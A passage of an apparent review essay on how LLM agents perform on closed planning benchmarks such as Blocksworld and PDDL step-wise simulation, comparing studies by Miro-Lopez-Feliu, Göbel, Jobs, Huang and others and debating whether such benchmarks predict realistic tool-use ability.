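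### Recognizing impossible tasks

The models identified impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 cases (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 were on a single Gripper task. The impossible tasks included a Logistics task whose destination city has no truck and a Blocksworld task whose goal is a tower that loops back on itself. The models declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. They almost always treated a task as solvable, so the fact that they attempted one was no evidence that it could be done.

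These figures come from an older kind of model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the prompts and agent designs they wanted to test were developed for models that don't reason at length by themselves. That choice suits their question about prompts, but it makes 40% a poor estimate for current agents. In the contest Corrêa and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 12 times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o.

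### An interface that allows second tries

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PyPDDLEngine, a more forgiving interface that lets an agent ask which actions are applicable, carry one out in a simulation, see the complete new state, and restart at any time. The researchers tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 102 Blocksworld problems from past planning competitions, with three minutes for each.

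| Method | Solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |
| Haiku, one action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |

Two versions of Fast Downward solved the same 87 problems and ran out of time on the other 15. Haiku solved three more problems when acting than when not, but used 5.7 times as many tokens. With one run per problem, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

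The whole-plan method also gave Haiku more than one try. A validator checked each plan, and if it was invalid, Haiku started again without learning what had gone wrong. It typically made two attempts on problems it solved and 15 on problems it failed. The experiment therefore compares many independent plans with one long interaction, within the same three minutes.

The agent also gave up on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, but the whole-plan method solved four of them. Göbel and colleagues think the agent got the wrong kind of feedback. The simulator confirms that an action was applicable, but not whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. A failed test can show a coding agent what is wrong with its program, whereas Haiku had to judge its own progress until it reached the goal. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal after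 each action, which would test this explanation.

Haiku's plans were often shorter than Fast Downward's, even when Fast Downward used its remaining time to look for shorter ones. On four medium-difficulty problems that every method solved, Haiku's whole plans averaged about 100 actions and Fast Downward's averaged 145. Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku was recalling solutions from its training data. But an efficient general procedure, like the one Gemini 3 Pro seemed to follow in the tests by Bohnet and colleagues, would also produce short plans. Telling the two explanations apart would require newly generated problems.

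### Planning first and then acting

In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) came close to building the agent in the proof. They connected a Blocksworld simulation to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving language models access to tools. They prompted o3 to look up the rules and the state, write a plan, check it with a tool, fix any errors, and only then move the blocks. The checking tool returns the first invalid action and the reason it is invalid.

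The benchmark has 50 problems in five groups of ten, which o3 attempted once each.

| Problems | Success | Plans written per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Some blocks need temporary moves | 70% | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible | 100% | 1.8 | $0.08 |
| Extra rules, such as no large block on a smaller one | 70% | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack visible | 60% | 3.1 | $0.63 |

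Overall, o3 solved 28 of the 40 solvable problems. It also recognized all ten impossible ones, so not every model fails to recognize impossible tasks. Its success on the impossible problems may partly reflect a greater tendency to give up, because it occasionally declared solvable problems impossible.

Jobs and colleagues did not ask o3 for whole plans without the tools, so their results can't show whether acting made the problems harder. The three studies also differ in several other ways:

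| | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Göbel and colleagues | Jobs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o and three others | Claude Haiku 4.5 | o3 |
| After an inapplicable action | The attempt fails | The agent can continue or start again | The agent gets an explanation |
| Tool for checking a whole plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Success with whole plans | 57.5% to 77.5% (GPT-4o) | 64% | Not tested |
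| Success when acting | 40% (GPT-4o) | 67% | 70% of solvable problems |

Models did much worse at acting than at planning only when a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. Differences between the models could explain some of this, but the penalty for mistakes probably matters too. In the shop, a mistaken call to get_order is easy to recover from, but a mistaken call to issue_refund is not.

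### Hiding part of the state

The problems with hidden blocks were the hardest for o3. It needed the most plans per problem, and for the first time it called tools with the wrong block names. These problems also show that a benchmark can require an agent to look for information while keeping a short list of actions and a strict checker.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. In 100 of its problems, an agent has to collect a coin from one of nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect, and its only actions are to move and to take the coin. A cautious agent plans only as far as it has explored, while a bold one guesses the missing connections, plans a complete route, and replans when a move fails.

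When the models could see the full map, the bold and cautious agents mostly did equally well. With the map hidden, their success rates were still similar, but the bold agents made many more failed moves and the cautious agents usually needed more calls to the language model. When the bold agents received statistics such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8", they made about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents. Without the statistics, they made only slightly fewer.

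The models treated these statistics almost as facts. Huang and colleagues supplied only accurate ones, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from misleading ones. In the maze, a bad guess leads to one failed move, but a shop agent that treated "most complaints concern the latest order" as a fact would sometimes refund the wrong item.

### Are closed benchmarks worth keeping?

Supporters of closed benchmarks value them because a program can check every step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that an overall success rate hides differences between runs. An agent can reach the goal after a forbidden action, fail because of one small mistake, or use up its whole budget attempting something impossible. A checker with an explicit model of the task can distinguish these cases.

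*Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for more rigor in planning research, also warns about "capability entanglement", meaning that one score on a realistic benchmark may combine reading, finding tools, remembering results, planning and formatting. A low score on PlanBench-XL, for example, could mean that an agent ordered its calls badly or that it never found the right tool. The paper also objects to using language models to judge plans. La Malfa and colleagues share this concern, because a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution.

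Critics reply that closed benchmarks leave out much of what makes an agent's work difficult. In *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models can succeed in simple, unchanging environments by matching familiar patterns. They want more tests with missing information, changing conditions, and long tasks in which early mistakes affect later steps. Blocksworld, for example, never requires an agent to find out missing information, such as whether a customer who writes "the kettle is broken" wants a refund or a replacement.

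Katz and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that strict standards may undervalue useful systems when a task has no precise definition of success. But they argue that such a task isn't yet a standard planning problem, and that researchers should find a well-defined version of it. For the refund, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a correct outcome when the request is ambiguous. They could do this for many requests, but the benchmark would then test only the ambiguities its designers had thought of.

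Katz and colleagues also criticize relying on Blocksworld. Putting every block on the table first, as Gemini models often did, solves any Blocksworld problem without search, although finding the shortest plan is computationally hard. Success in Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence of general planning ability. They also recommend newly generated problems, like those Corrêa and colleagues used, and point to programs that can produce them for more than 60 domains.

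The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a checker can have complete rules that the agent can't see. Someone could build a refund desk on a hidden PDDL model and give the agent only the tool schemas. The checker could still certify each step under the hidden rules, which the agent would have to discover. None of the three studies of acting in a closed domain did this. Göbel and colleagues gave the model the PDDL, and the other two supplied the rules through tools. Their results therefore isolate the effect of acting through tool calls and provide almost no evidence about the effect of unstated preconditions.

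### Do scores on the two kinds of test rise together?

The most direct evidence would come from comparing many models' scores on a Blocksworld-style test with their scores on a benchmark of realistic tool use, but no published study appears to have done this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest both in the contest run by Corrêa and colleagues and on PlanBench-XL, but one model isn't enough to establish a correlation.

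Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models on both direct planning and acting with ReAct. The models rank in the same order on both, and the scores have a correlation of 0.99. When each model plans with its best prompt instead, the two weakest swap places. Relative skill mostly carried over, even though the scores fell. But four models is a very small sample, and both scores come from the same closed tasks.

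Studies of other kinds of tests disagree about whether skill on one carries over to another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that models rank similarly across many benchmarks, as they would if most scores depended on one general ability. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between agent benchmarks, which included customer service and software repair, and tests of knowledge, mathematics or short programs. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. When a comparison mixes old and new models, almost any two benchmarks will correlate, because newer models do better on both. Among models of similar strength, small differences in training can reverse their ranking from one benchmark to another.

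*PACE* (2026) had more success by selecting individual questions. From 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents, it chose the 100 questions whose results best predicted how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks. The predictions were good, including for models not used in the selection. The method kept only the most informative questions, so its success doesn't mean that any of the 19 benchmarks as a whole would predict agent scores. The same approach could show whether Blocksworld problems are among the most informative.
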